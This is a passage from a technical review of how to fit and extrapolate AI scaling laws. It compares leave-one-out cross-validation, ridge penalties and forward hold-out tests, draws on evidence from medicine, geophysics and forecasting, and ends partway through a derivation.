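These are averages over many possible ladders, and a single ladder's score is noisy. If the true relationship is straight and the noise is normally distributed, the quadratic has the lower leave-one-out error about one time in five. When c is 0.4s, the quadratic forecasts better, but it has the lower leave-one-out error a little under half the time.

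Leave-one-out has long been used to choose the terms in power laws. *Extracting scaling laws from numerical dynamo models* (2013) used it to choose the variables for log-linear fits to simulations of magnetic dynamos. The paper also notes that several other selection methods, including Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the bootstrap, are equivalent to leave-one-out in large samples. Switching to one of these methods is therefore unlikely to solve the extrapolation problem.

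### Choosing the strength of a penalty

Leave-one-out does catch a penalty that is badly wrong within the pilot range. In the example with a slope of −0.1 and noise of 0.01, a ridge penalty of 1 nearly tripled the forecast error. It also raised the root-mean-square leave-one-out error from about 0.0135 to 0.030, so the analyst would reject that penalty.

The analyst would also reject a penalty that helps only beyond the pilot range. In the fit to log L without subtracting the loss floor, a penalty of 3 cuts the forecast error at 10²⁴ FLOPs by about 70% but raises the leave-one-out error from 0.016 to 0.028. The leave-one-out error rises because it is computed only on the pilot runs, which the penalised line fits worse.

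Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, identify a separate bias against strong penalties. Leaving out a high value lowers the average of the remaining data, and leaving out a low value raises it, so across the whole procedure the training average is perfectly negatively correlated with the value to be predicted. A heavily penalised model predicts close to the training average, so it tends to predict lower when the left-out value is high and higher when it is low.

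One test of this bias used random data, where no model can do better than guessing. The measure was how often ridge-penalised logistic regression gave a positive case a higher score than a negative one, which should happen half the time. Under leave-one-out, the average was 0.48 with the weakest penalty and exactly zero with the strongest penalties. On a medical dataset, the bias led to a much weaker penalty under leave-one-out than under the corrected procedure.

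Their correction for classification removes a second training observation, of the opposite class, to keep the training average constant. For regression, it removes the observation that brings the average closest to that of the full dataset without going past it. In tests on 19 real regression datasets, the correction raised the median R² from 0.15 to 0.17 when the models used only two summary predictors. With all the predictors, the median stayed at 0.44, although results improved slightly across the datasets.

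Leave-one-out probably biases the error estimate for a scaling fit only slightly, because the large biases reported for it concern rankings that pool predictions from different fits. In simulations with 50 or 100 observations, *On resampling methods for model assessment in penalized and unpenalized logistic regression* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2021) found that leave-one-out badly underestimated a pooled ranking score, especially for ridge, but was nearly unbiased for the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. The bias is also small in a simple case where the true curve is flat and the fit is an average of five runs. The expected leave-one-out squared error is then 1.25s², where s² is the noise variance of one run, against a true value of 1.20s² for a new run.

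The correction would also remove much of the data from a short ladder. Loss falls steadily with compute, so when the analyst leaves out the largest run, balancing the average means dropping one of the smallest runs too, which leaves three runs to fit.

A penalty chosen by leave-one-out may need rescaling before the analyst uses it on the full ladder. Liu and Dobriban (2019), in *Ridge Regression*, show that K-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into K parts and leaves out one at a time, picks too large a penalty in large datasets because each fit uses fewer observations. They recommend multiplying the chosen penalty by (K − 1)/K, which would be 0.8 for leave-one-out on five runs. This correction applies when the fit weighs the penalty against the average squared error. If the analyst weighs it against the sum, as in the five-run example, the best penalty doesn't depend on the number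 of runs and needs no correction. The gains from the correction were tiny in their two real-data examples.

An alternative is to estimate the penalty from a Bayesian model. Tew and colleagues put a prior on the typical size of the coefficients and estimate that size along with the coefficients. They compared this with leave-one-out on 24 real datasets, repeatedly splitting each at random into 70% training and 30% test data. For ordinary linear fits, the two methods scored about the same on almost every dataset. They differed mainly when the fits included interactions and powers of the predictors, which in some cases created far more coefficients than observations.

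With 111 training observations and 1,076 predictors, for example, the Bayesian fit had an R² of 0.90 on the test data. Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out from a grid that went down to 10⁻¹⁰ gave an R² of about −4,000, because the chosen penalty was far too small. Excluding very small penalties from the grid raised the R² to 0.89. The Bayesian method also failed in some cases, including two third-order fits where its R² values were −1.09 and −1.38 while leave-one-out scored about zero.

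These tests used random splits, so they don't measure extrapolation, but they suggest that leave-one-out is most dangerous when a penalised fit has many predictors and few runs. Tew and colleagues explain why with an extreme case in which each coefficient depends on a single observation. Removing that observation removes all the information about its coefficient, so the score is the same for every penalty. A ladder with only one run at a high ratio of tokens to parameters is close to this case for any term that only that run can determine. A Bayesian penalty doesn't automatically solve the problem for a line with one slope, because a single coefficient gives little information about the typical size of coefficients and the prior has to supply the rest.

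### A low score doesn't mean an accurate line

For a line fitted by ordinary least squares, the leave-one-out error estimates the average error of the fitting procedure over many datasets, rather than the error of that particular line. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) prove in *Cross-validation* that if the linear form is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance, then for given inputs the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted line's own error.

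A least-squares fit's residuals are independent of its coefficients. Cross-validation error depends only on the residuals, and the model's true error depends only on the coefficients, so the two errors are independent. The forecast at 10²⁴ FLOPs also depends only on the coefficients, so its accuracy is independent of cross-validation error too. If two teams train the same five-run ladder with different random seeds, and one gets half the leave-one-out error of the other, that team's forecast is no more likely to be accurate.

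The result depends on the form being correct. If the true curve bends, the residuals reflect the bend, and a high leave-one-out error is a useful warning that the form may be wrong. Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals around a cross-validation error are too narrow, because each observation is used for both training and testing. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 predictors, the standard 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time.

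Refitting without each run also shows how much the fitted constants move. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* did this for the five-parameter law and found that changes in A and its exponent offset each other, as did changes in B and its exponent, much as in Choshen and colleagues' fits. Predictions within the pilot range therefore barely changed even though the constants did, so a good leave-one-out score does not show that an exponent is accurate.

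### Checkpoints, repeats and long lists of formulas

Leave-one-out error assumes that the noise in each observation is independent of the rest. Checkpoints from one training run violate this because they share a random seed, a data order and any other quirks of that run. When one checkpoint is left out, the fit still includes its neighbours, which contain most of the information needed to predict it.

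As an extreme case, suppose each of the five runs enters the fit ten times with identical noise. The fitted curve is unchanged, but each copy has a tenth of the original leverage. If the true relationship is a straight line, the expected leave-one-out error falls from 1.82s² to 0.65s² for the line and from 4.53s² to 0.44s² for the quadratic. The quadratic now has the lower leave-one-out error, although its expected squared forecast error is still six times the line's. Real checkpoints are not exact copies, but they bias leave-one-out error in the same direction.

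The remedy is to leave out a whole run at a time, with all its checkpoints. Extra checkpoints can still improve the fit, as Choshen and colleagues found, but they don't count as extra runs in the check. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their own refits by using only the last checkpoint of each run unless they state otherwise. Repeated runs with different seeds have independent noise but share the formula's error at that scale, so leaving out one repeat hardly tests the formula. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trained every model five times and calculated losses from the averaged predictions, which gives one observation per configuration.

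Choosing the form with the lowest leave-one-out error from many candidates also favours forms that were lucky on these particular runs. The error can vary widely by chance. In the five-run example where the true trend is a straight line, the standard deviation of the line's leave-one-out error is 1.59s², nearly as large as its mean. If ten forms were equally good, and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, the lowest score would be about 31% too low on average. Scores for different forms fitted to the same runs are correlated, so the real effect is usually smaller, but the lowest score is still too optimistic to report as that form's expected error.

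A nested check gives a fairer estimate of the error. The analyst leaves out one run, chooses the form and penalty from scratch using only the others, and then predicts the missing run. With five runs in total, the inner checks fit only three at a time, so the quadratic passes through all three.

### Holding out the largest runs

A forward hold-out fits the smaller runs and predicts the largest, which is much closer to what the developer needs. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing extrapolation this way and inspecting the residuals for patterns. Several consecutive residuals with the same sign among the larger runs can reveal a bend that the average error does not show.

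The largest run is usually the most informative for the forecast, so holding it out makes the forecast less precise. Without it, the standard deviation of the five-run forecast at 10²⁴ FLOPs rises from 1.34s to 2.07s for the line and from 3.97s to 9.7s for the quadratic. The analyst should therefore use the hold-out to choose and assess a method, then refit that method to all the runs before making the real forecast.

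With so few runs, holding out the largest is also a poor way to choose between forms. If the largest of five runs is held out and c is zero, the expected squared error is 2.5s² for the line and 8.75s² for the quadratic. The line keeps the lower expected error until c reaches 0.5s, which is slightly worse than the 0.47s for leave-one-out. Holding out two runs and predicting the largest from the three smallest matches the two-decade gap to the real target. But the quadratic then fits three constants to three runs, and the line has the lower expected error until c is about 1.2s. Forward tests show more realistically how large extrapolation errors can be, but they fit each form to fewer runs than the final fit will use, which is unfair to forms with more constants.

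A longer ladder of training runs allows several forward tests, in which a law fitted to smaller runs predicts larger ones. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) set thresholds on the amount of pretraining and fine-tuning data, fitted its laws to the points below both thresholds, and tested them on the points above, repeating this for every combination of thresholds. Its fits also used a ridge-type penalty, whose settings differed between versions of the law. *Skaling* (2026) separates two kinds of hold-out, one that removes corners of the grid of model sizes and data amounts and one that removes the runs that used the most compute. Which formula predicts best can depend on the hold-out rule.

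*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) shows that forward errors can be much larger than interpolation errors. It fits a law with 26 constants to models of six sizes trained on mixtures of text, images and audio, with 40 runs per size. Leaving out each of the four middle sizes in turn gave errors between 0.006 and 0.007 in log loss. Predicting the largest size from the two smallest gave an error of 0.043, which fell to 0.035, 0.022 and 0.009 when the fit included three, four and five sizes. The last error is close to the interpolation errors, but the largest model was only 1.7 times the size of the next largest.

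In the same study, one exponent looked more stable than it was. The exponent relating model size to audio loss averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.06, across the four fits that left out the middle sizes, but it was 4.25 when the team fitted only the two smallest sizes.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law that predicts the reward a board-game model earns after reinforcement learning. The team left out each of 36 runs in turn and found an error of 0.0194 in reward. This check was slightly too easy because the curve that predicts pretraining loss was not refitted without the missing run. The team then removed each model size in turn and refitted everything. The error was between 0.013 and 0.017 for the three smaller sizes but 0.048 for the largest, about 2.5 times the error from leaving out single runs. The team uses 0.048 as its best estimate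 of the extrapolation error at the largest size it trained, and treats forecasts for still larger models as uncertain by at least that much.

Leaving out a whole size doesn't always test how well the law predicts larger models, however. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which studies models that look up text in a database, found an average error of 33.4% after removing the smallest of its six sizes, 30 million parameters. Removing any one of the other five, including the largest at 3 billion, gave an error between 5.3% and 8.0%. Leaving out individual curves instead of an entire size gave an error of 6.3%. An average over all six sizes would therefore largely reflect the law's poor predictions for very small models, which developers don't need to forecast.

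### Comparing the two kinds of error in one study

Published leave-one-out and forward errors are easy to misread, even within a single paper. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) extends the five-parameter law to models that train on repeated or paraphrased text. It replaces D with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of each one relative to a fresh token. Three more constants for each type of extra data determine how η changes with model size and the amounts of fresh and extra data.

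The study reports a leave-one-out error of 0.020 in log loss, and an error of 0.079 when a fit to models with 14 and 30 million parameters is used to predict models with 60 to 600 million. These figures cover different data and different fits, so the fourfold difference can't be attributed solely to extrapolation being less accurate than interpolation.

The leave-one-out figure covers the 108 runs with repeated data that remained after the team removed the points with the worst residuals across the whole dataset, about 4% of the total. Removing outliers first makes the score look better than it should, because a future run could be an outlier too. The team also held B and its exponent fixed at values from an earlier fit, so the check tested only the part of the law that describes repetition.

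The cross-scale figure covers 307 points, of which 103 were used in the fit and 204 were held out. A fairer baseline is the error on the 103 fitted points, which was 0.048. Relative to that baseline, the error grew by about 65% beyond the fitted sizes. When the team added a third model size, 60 million parameters, to the fit, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.047 and 0.049. But the error on fitted points is not a leave-one-out error, so the study doesn't compare leave-one-out and forward errors on the same runs.

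Qin and colleagues used leave-one-out more narrowly, to compare nine formulas for η. The formula they chose scored 0.020 and the best scored 0.019. They treated the two as tied and chose partly for theoretical reasons, such as requiring the first repeated token to be worth as much as a fresh one. This was reasonable because such a small difference between formulas fitted to the same runs is weak evidence about larger models.

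The most demanding forward test uses runs that don't exist when the analyst fits the law, so the analyst can't choose the formula to suit the results. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs on particle-physics data, then trained five more models with up to 113 times that compute. The predictions were off by 0.26% of the loss on average and 0.66% at most. Such a test lets the analyst fit the law to every pilot run, but it adds the cost of training the larger models.

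## Direct tests of penalised and linear fits in other sciences

AI developers seldom have more than a few ladders for comparing fitting methods. Researchers in materials science, medicine, geophysics and business forecasting have more data and have directly tested several parts of the question, though no single test covers all of it. The studies that extrapolate mostly fit lines without a penalty, while those that test penalties mostly predict new cases from the same population.

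### Linear fits on unfamiliar materials

*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest comparison of simple and flexible forms. It uses nine datasets of 158 to 4,175 rows, with targets such as melting points, concrete strength and fish weight. For each dataset, it makes ten splits that require extrapolation and ten that don't, giving 90 tasks of each kind.

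In the extrapolation tasks, an algorithm grouped the rows into 3 to 10 clusters with similar inputs. Each whole cluster was then randomly assigned to the training, validation or test set, so the models had to make predictions for clusters outside the training data. In the interpolation tasks, individual rows were randomly assigned to the three sets.

The linear model had a single predictor, chosen by random search. The search generated 500,000 products, each multiplying together two to five powers or logarithms of the original variables, and kept the one with the strongest correlation with the target in the validation set. For concrete, one such product was the square root of the cement content times the fourth root of the age, divided by the square root of the fine aggregate and by the water content to the power 1.5. A regression on a product like this is a constant plus a coefficient times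 some powers, the same form as a scaling law with a loss floor.

The rival models were random forests and neural networks that used all the original variables.

| Task | Error, single-feature line | Error, forests and networks | Tasks the line won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

The errors are medians, given as a fraction of the standard deviation of the test values. A model that predicted the test average for every row would score 1, so neither kind of model extrapolated well. In extrapolation, the line's error was only 5% higher than that of the flexible models, mainly because the flexible models had become much worse.

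Results also varied widely between datasets. For fish weight and the heat capacity of organic molecules, the line did better on almost every extrapolation task. For both, the search had found products that explained over 85% of the variance. Loss curves probably resemble these two datasets more than the other seven, since a single power law usually explains nearly all the variation in loss across a ladder.

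However, parts of the study's design favoured the linear fit. The search for its predictor used target values from the validation cluster, which were not available to the flexible models, so the linear fit drew on extra information about what holds outside the training data. The overall figures also pool neural networks with random forests, which can't follow a trend beyond their training range. The regressions had no penalty, so the study tests only whether a simpler form extrapolates better, and it found close to a tie.

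*Constructing and explaining machine learning models for chemistry* (2025) included penalised linear fits in a test that trained models on one family of boron compounds and applied them to another. The average error was about nine times as large for Bayesian ridge as for a neural network, and about seven times as large for the lasso. Cross-validation would not have revealed the problem with linear fits, since an unpenalised regression on all the descriptors had an average error of 8 within the first family and 693 on the second. The test covers only one pair of families, though, and switching between them is more like changing the training recipe than scaling up the same one.

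### Penalties estimated from too little data

Medical statisticians have studied penalties closely because they often predict a patient's outcome from many measurements and few cases. Penalised fits have performed well on average in this field. In simulations based on 128 cancer patients, *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* found that all the shrinkage methods it tested gave better-calibrated risk predictions than an unpenalised fit, although ridge tended to pull them too close to the average.

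Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, accept that penalties help on average, but they are concerned that an analyst has only one dataset, and a small dataset contains little information about how strong the penalty should be. They demonstrated this with a shrinkage factor, a number that multiplies every fitted coefficient, much as ridge scaled down the slope in the five-run example. They estimated the factor on 1,000 resampled copies of each dataset and recorded how much it varied.

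| Target | R² in full dataset | Factor, full dataset | Factor, small subsample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, low-risk patients | 0.23 | 0.94 (0.77 to 1.18), 262 patients | 0.78 (0.43 to 1.21), 50 patients |
| Blood pressure, high-risk patients | 0.56 | 0.98 (0.87 to 1.10), 253 patients | 0.84 (0.52 to 1.10), 50 patients |
| Lung function, children | 0.81 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04), 654 children | About 1 (0.9 to 1.1), 20 children |

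The ranges cover 95% of the resampled estimates. With 50 low-risk patients, the range ran from cutting the coefficients by more than half to increasing them by a fifth. For ten of those patients, the predicted blood pressure differed by more than 10 mmHg between the two ends of the range. But 20 children were enough to show that the lung-function model needed almost no shrinkage, because its predictors explained most of the variation.

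The reason is that the best penalty depends on the size of the true coefficients, which the analyst is trying to estimate in the first place. Take a single slope b whose estimate has variance v. The factor that minimises the average squared error is

$$\frac{b^2}{b^2 + v}.$$

The analyst doesn't know b, and using its estimate in the formula makes the penalty too weak when the estimate is too steep and too strong when it is too shallow. Suppose the true slope is two standard errors from zero, which makes the best factor 0.8. If noise pushes the estimate up to three standard errors, the formula gives 0.9, although a factor of 0.67 would recover the true slope. If noise pushes it down to one standard error, the formula gives 0.5, although recovering the true slope would take a factor of 2.

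In *To tune or not to tune*, Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) simulated rare medical outcomes in datasets of 100 to 500 patients. The penalties that the usual tuning methods chose were mostly negatively correlated with the best penalties for the same datasets.

They also give an example of how fragile leave-one-out can be, using two datasets of 100 people that have one yes-or-no predictor and differ only in one person's outcome. For one dataset, leave-one-out chose the smallest penalty available, 0.000001. For the other, it chose the largest, 100, which reduced the coefficient to 0.06, whereas two methods that don't tune a penalty gave 0.55 and 0.65. This is an extreme case because yes-or-no outcomes carry little information per observation, but one unusual pilot run in a ladder could cause the same kind of problem.

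Šinkovec and colleagues recommend fixing the penalty in advance, based on what is known about plausible effects. In their simulations, this gave much more accurate coefficients than tuning the penalty. It also predicted better when the predictors had strong effects and none were useless. When the model included useless predictors, tuning by cross-validation generally predicted better.

Riley and colleagues also ran simulations, with 20 predictors and between 100 and 1,000 patients. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions are spread out by the right amount. In the smallest samples, the slope ranged from about 0 to 5 for some penalised methods. They conclude that penalties are least reliable when the analyst needs them most, and recommend collecting enough data to keep the expected shrinkage at 10% or less.

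That advice isn't much use to a developer who can afford only eight pilot runs, and it may be too pessimistic about accuracy. *Think before you shrink* (van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues, 2023) drew 400 subsets of 50 people from blood-pressure data on 21,570, with 17 predictors, of which five were pure noise. The estimated ridge penalty varied between subsets by a factor of roughly 7 to 20, which confirms the instability. Ridge still predicted better on average than least squares or the lasso. Ordinary ridge needed about 85 people, and least squares about 135, to match the accuracy of the paper's best ridge fit on 50.

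The best fit used two penalties, one for age, sex and body mass index, which earlier studies had linked to blood pressure, and one for everything else. Leaving those three predictors unpenalised worked about as well in the larger subsets, of 200 people. A single penalty is a compromise that shrinks the strong coefficients too much and the useless ones too little. For a scaling fit, this suggests leaving the slope on log compute unpenalised and penalising only the less certain terms.

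In the same tests, ridge's 95% intervals for the average outcome contained the true value 94% of the time and were about a third narrower than those from least squares. With two penalties, coverage fell to 90%, but a Bayesian version that allowed for uncertainty in the penalties raised it to 97%. These tests used new people from the same population, so they don't show how the intervals would perform in extrapolation.

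### Leave-one-out and the Earth's magnetic field

Geophysicists have a problem much more like the developer's. Moving liquid iron in the Earth's outer core generates the planet's magnetic field, but computers can simulate this only under conditions far milder than the real ones. So researchers fit power laws to the simulations and extrapolate them to the core's conditions.

*Extracting scaling laws from numerical dynamo models* used 116 simulations from a database of 185 and fitted lines to the logarithms of the data, without a penalty. Earlier theoretical work had proposed that heat transport, flow velocity and magnetic field strength each depend only on a single measure of how strongly heat drives the flow. The reasoning was that diffusion, such as friction within the fluid, has little effect in the core.

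Leave-one-out gave a different result. For flow velocity and field strength, it also selected the magnetic Prandtl number, the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its magnetic diffusivity. Adding it cut the leave-one-out error by 74% for velocity and 65% for field strength. For heat transport, the second predictor selected was instead the Ekman number, the ratio of viscous to rotational effects. Its exponent was only 0.03, and it was no longer selected under another assumption about the errors.

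When applied to the Earth with the usual estimate of how fast the core flows, the larger laws predicted a magnetic field of about 0.1 millitesla, which is 10 to 40 times too weak. The simpler laws from theory agreed much better with what geophysicists believe about the core.

The extra predictor's exponent in the velocity law was 18 times its standard error, so it almost certainly describes something real in the simulations. But the core's magnetic Prandtl number is about 2,000 times smaller than the lowest in the simulations. In the law that predicts field strength from velocity, the extra term changes the prediction by a factor of about 5 across the simulated range, and by a further factor of nearly 7 between that range and the core. If the dependence weakens at low values, as the study suggests it might, leave-one-out checks on these simulations could not have detected the weakening.

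This is a good argument for using theory to limit which terms enter a long extrapolation, but it doesn't clearly show that the simpler law is better. Nobody can measure the flow deep inside the core, and the usual estimate covers only large-scale motion near its surface. Leave-one-out also kept all three candidate predictors for another quantity, the rate at which the core turns magnetic energy into heat, and produced a plausible estimate of 3 to 8 terawatts.

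### Simple and complex forecasting methods

Business and economic forecasters have debated for decades whether simple methods predict as well as complex ones. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons. Simple methods were at least as accurate as complex ones in 81 comparisons. In the 25 papers where the difference in error could be calculated, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. Among methods that extrapolate a series from its own past, simple ones did at least as well in 51 of 62 comparisons, almost the same proportion.

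The 27% figure is less relevant to scaling laws than it looks. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people using the forecast can understand it, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from that definition. By their standard, an average of many forecasts is simple and a Bayesian regression is complex. They also decided which method in each comparison was simpler, and they describe their estimates as crude.

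The damped trend, a successful forecasting method, extrapolates a recent trend but fades it towards zero, much as ridge flattens a slope. In a contest on 3,003 series, neural networks were 3.4% less accurate than damped trends. Giving every predictor equal weight, instead of estimating the weights, reduced the error of nine models of US presidential elections by 5%. Equal weighting is like an infinitely strong penalty on differences between the coefficients.

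Complex methods did better in later forecasting competitions. According to *FACTS-MAS* (2026), the winner of the M4 competition combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives more weight to recent data. In the M5 competition, on Walmart's sales, machine-learning methods beat statistical ones. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*, call this strong evidence that complex methods can be more accurate, but note that it was the first such result and argue that it may not happen again. M5 had over 40,000 related series from one company, which gave a flexible model far more data than a single ladder of training runs would.

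Evidence on the newest forecasting models, which are large neural networks pretrained on many time series, is harder to interpret. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) cites an analysis of 401 datasets used to test 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data, and even a small overlap can change the measured error considerably. Critics also say that the classical methods in these tests were poorly tuned.

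### How closely these cases resemble a training ladder

The largest difference is in the noise. The line through the five-run example has an R² of about 0.997, against 0.23 for the low-risk blood-pressure model. Its slope is so well determined that the formula for the best shrinkage factor gives 0.999 whichever way the noise falls. Five precise runs can therefore show how much to shrink, which the data from 262 patients did not. An analyst with runs this precise is unlikely to choose a harmful penalty.

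The medical evidence becomes more relevant as the analyst adds predictors. A fit to 16 runs with seven recipe features would have about two runs per predictor, compared with seven patients per predictor in the smallest blood-pressure sample. Some of those features would probably have weak effects, and their coefficients could be as uncertain as a clinical model's even if the loss measurements were precise. A penalty could help, particularly if the analyst sets it from earlier ladders and leaves the slope on compute unpenalised.

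The comparison is weakest on how far the fits are extrapolated. The medical studies don't extrapolate at all, and a test cluster in Muckley and colleagues' tasks could even lie between two training clusters. The dynamo laws are extrapolated much further than any developer would go, since the core's Ekman number is over 30 million times smaller than the lowest one simulated. The same kind of mistake would therefore give a developer a smaller forecast error. If a fit included an extra factor of compute to the power 0.02 that held only within the pilot range, the forecast of excess loss would be off by about 10% at 100 times the largest pilot run, and by about 19% at 5,000 times.

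## Controlled tests with simulated runs and purpose-trained small models

Researchers can get closer to the developer's problem by simulating pilot runs from a curve they have chosen, or by training hundreds of very small language models. A simulation gives the exact error of every forecast, and small models take little enough compute that a team can change one feature of the ladder at a time. The main experiments of this kind measure how much researchers can learn about the curve from a set of runs, which limits what any fit can achieve, penalised or not. They don't test a penalised line directly.

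### Many curves that fit almost equally well

Mlodozeniec and Frei simulated ten training runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs. The true curve was a power law whose exponent dropped from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the range, with 2% noise. They designed the test so that several different curves would fit well. They then fitted a law with three constants, E + A/Cᵃ, and found two sets of constants with fitting errors within 0.12% of each other. The two fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75. They call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

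The standard fitting procedure doesn't reveal the problem, because it produces only one curve and doesn't show whether a better one exists or how many others are nearly as good.

Mlodozeniec and Frei's alternative is a branch-and-bound search. They rewrite the law so that raising any constant never lowers the predicted loss at any pilot run. The search works with boxes, each with a range of values for every constant. Setting all the constants in a box to their lowest values gives the lowest loss the box can predict for each run, and setting them to their highest gives the highest. If a run's measured loss falls outside the interval between these two predictions, every curve in the box misses it by at least its distance from the interval. Combining these minimum errors across the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting error of any curve in the box.

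If that bound is worse than the best curve found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation. It stops when the best curve is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound. This proves that no other constants in the search range fit better by more than the tolerance. A second search of the same kind finds the highest and lowest forecasts among curves that fit nearly as well as the best.

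For the ten simulated runs, the search proved that the better of the two fits had an error within 0.02% of the smallest possible. The curves within 1% of the smallest error predicted losses from 0.120 to 0.239 at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, but the true curve gives 0.045 at that scale. The proof covers only how closely the three-constant law fits the runs, so even a complete list of the near-best curves misses the true one if the law has the wrong form. Here the exponent of the true curve drops, but the law can flatten only by approaching a floor, so the fits include a floor that doesn't exist.

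The results for the four published ladders are less certain. Each ladder had between 81 and 149 runs, and the law had the usual five constants. The standard procedure, run from 3,125 starting points, ended with a fitting error between 2% and 180% above the smallest possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one, and these gave the 14- to 146-fold differences in compute. If excess loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, using 14 times as much compute removes about a third of the excess loss, and using 146 times as much removes about half.

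Certifying the range of forecasts for a five-constant law at such tight tolerances would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used an ordinary local search, which can miss extreme curves. The true ranges could therefore be wider. On the other hand, a fit with an error 180% above the smallest is a loose standard for accepting curves, and a better optimiser would exclude many of those that passed. Adding starting points does not reliably improve the fit. On the Llama 3 ladder, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

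### What a penalty would do to the near-equal curves

Almost any penalty on the constants would make the fit settle on one curve, because the fitting errors of the two curves in the simulation differ by less than 10⁻⁷. The penalty would make the forecast look stable even though the runs barely distinguish the curves.

The favoured curve depends on which constant the analyst penalises. Shrinking the exponent towards zero favours a flatter power law with a lower floor, and so a lower forecast. That would have helped here, since the true loss was below the whole range. If the true curve had levelled off instead, the same penalty would have made the forecast worse, and the ten runs could have looked much the same. Leave-one-out error is unlikely to identify the better curve, because the curves almost coincide over the pilot range and separate only beyond it. A shrinkage target taken from earlier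 ladders is better justified, since it adds evidence that the ten runs lack.

Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend considering the whole range of near-best forecasts. This range isn't a confidence interval, because the 1% tolerance is arbitrary and the range is calculated as if each measured loss were exact, although another random seed would have given a slightly different one. With ten runs and normally distributed noise, a conventional 90% interval would include curves with a squared error up to at least 30% above the minimum, so it would be wider than the 1% range.

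### Parabolas at fixed compute

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* compares IsoFLOP fitting, a popular way of fitting scaling laws that uses only linear regressions, with fitting the five-parameter law directly. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced IsoFLOP fitting to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. For each of several budgets, the developer trains models of different sizes, giving larger ones fewer tokens so that every run uses the full budget. Plotted against the log of model size, the losses at each budget form a rough U. The analyst fits a parabola to each U, takes the model size at its lowest point, and fits a straight line to the logs of these best sizes against log compute.

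No step needs a starting guess. But each parabola has three constants and the final line has two, so five budgets require 17 constants, compared with five for the whole loss formula.

The U isn't exactly a parabola either. When the exponents for N and D differ, one side is steeper than the other, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola moves away from the true optimum. In noise-free simulated runs with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the estimated best number of tokens was 0.3% too low when the models ranged from half to twice the best size, and 5.1% too low when they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. With more unequal exponents, of about 0.46 and 0.15, the two errors were 1.7% and 23%. The shift is the same at every budget, so it changes the height of the final line but not its slope.

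Runs that are poorly centred on the best model size cause another error. The developer doesn't know that size in advance, so the models at one budget may be mostly too large or too small. If the centring gets worse as compute increases, the slope of the final line changes too, and the error grows with the length of the extrapolation. In simulations that combined this drift with the more unequal exponents, the recommended number of tokens at 10²⁴ FLOPs was off by up to 35%.

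Real ladders appear to have these faults. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, fitting parabolas to the published Llama 3 runs gives a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit does. By the study's estimate, using the higher count would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). This assumes the direct fit is correct, and nobody has trained both models to check. The two methods nearly agreed after the team removed off-centre runs and budgets where the U was too shallow to locate its lowest point, so the layout of the runs probably explains most of the gap.

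Parabolas also did worse under ideal conditions, with equal exponents and perfectly centred runs. When noise was added, their estimates of the exponent that governs the best allocation had about eight times the variance of those from direct fits. This is probably because each parabola is fitted only to the runs at one budget, whereas the five-parameter law uses every run to estimate the same constants. A method built from linear regressions is therefore not necessarily simpler or more stable.

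Direct fitting has its own risks. In a harder test with more noise, unequal exponents and drifting centres, the study made 9,216 fits with each method and recorded the largest error in the exponent for the best model size.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Parabolas at fixed compute | 716% |
| Five constants, one random starting point | 296% |
| Five constants, grid of starting points, squared error in the loss | 74% |
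| Hoffmann and colleagues' direct procedure | 44% |
| Search over the two exponents, linear regression for the rest | 34% |

The method in the last row has a much better-conditioned search. In a simulated example, the condition number was about 3.5 × 10¹¹ for all five constants together and about 11 for the two exponents alone. The first number is so large mainly because small changes in A and B barely affect the fit, while small changes in the exponents affect it greatly. A ridge penalty would also lower the condition number, but it would bias the constants away from their best-fitting values. Separating the linear constants from the exponents avoids that bias, so it makes sense to try it before adding a penalty for numerical reasons.

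### When all the runs use similar ratios

No optimiser can recover information that the runs don't contain. Kricheli and colleagues studied one common case, a ladder with a fixed ratio k of tokens to parameters. Substituting D = kN into the data term of the five-parameter law gives

$$\frac{B}{D^{b}} = \frac{B}{k^{b}} \cdot \frac{1}{N^{a}} \cdot N^{a-b}.$$

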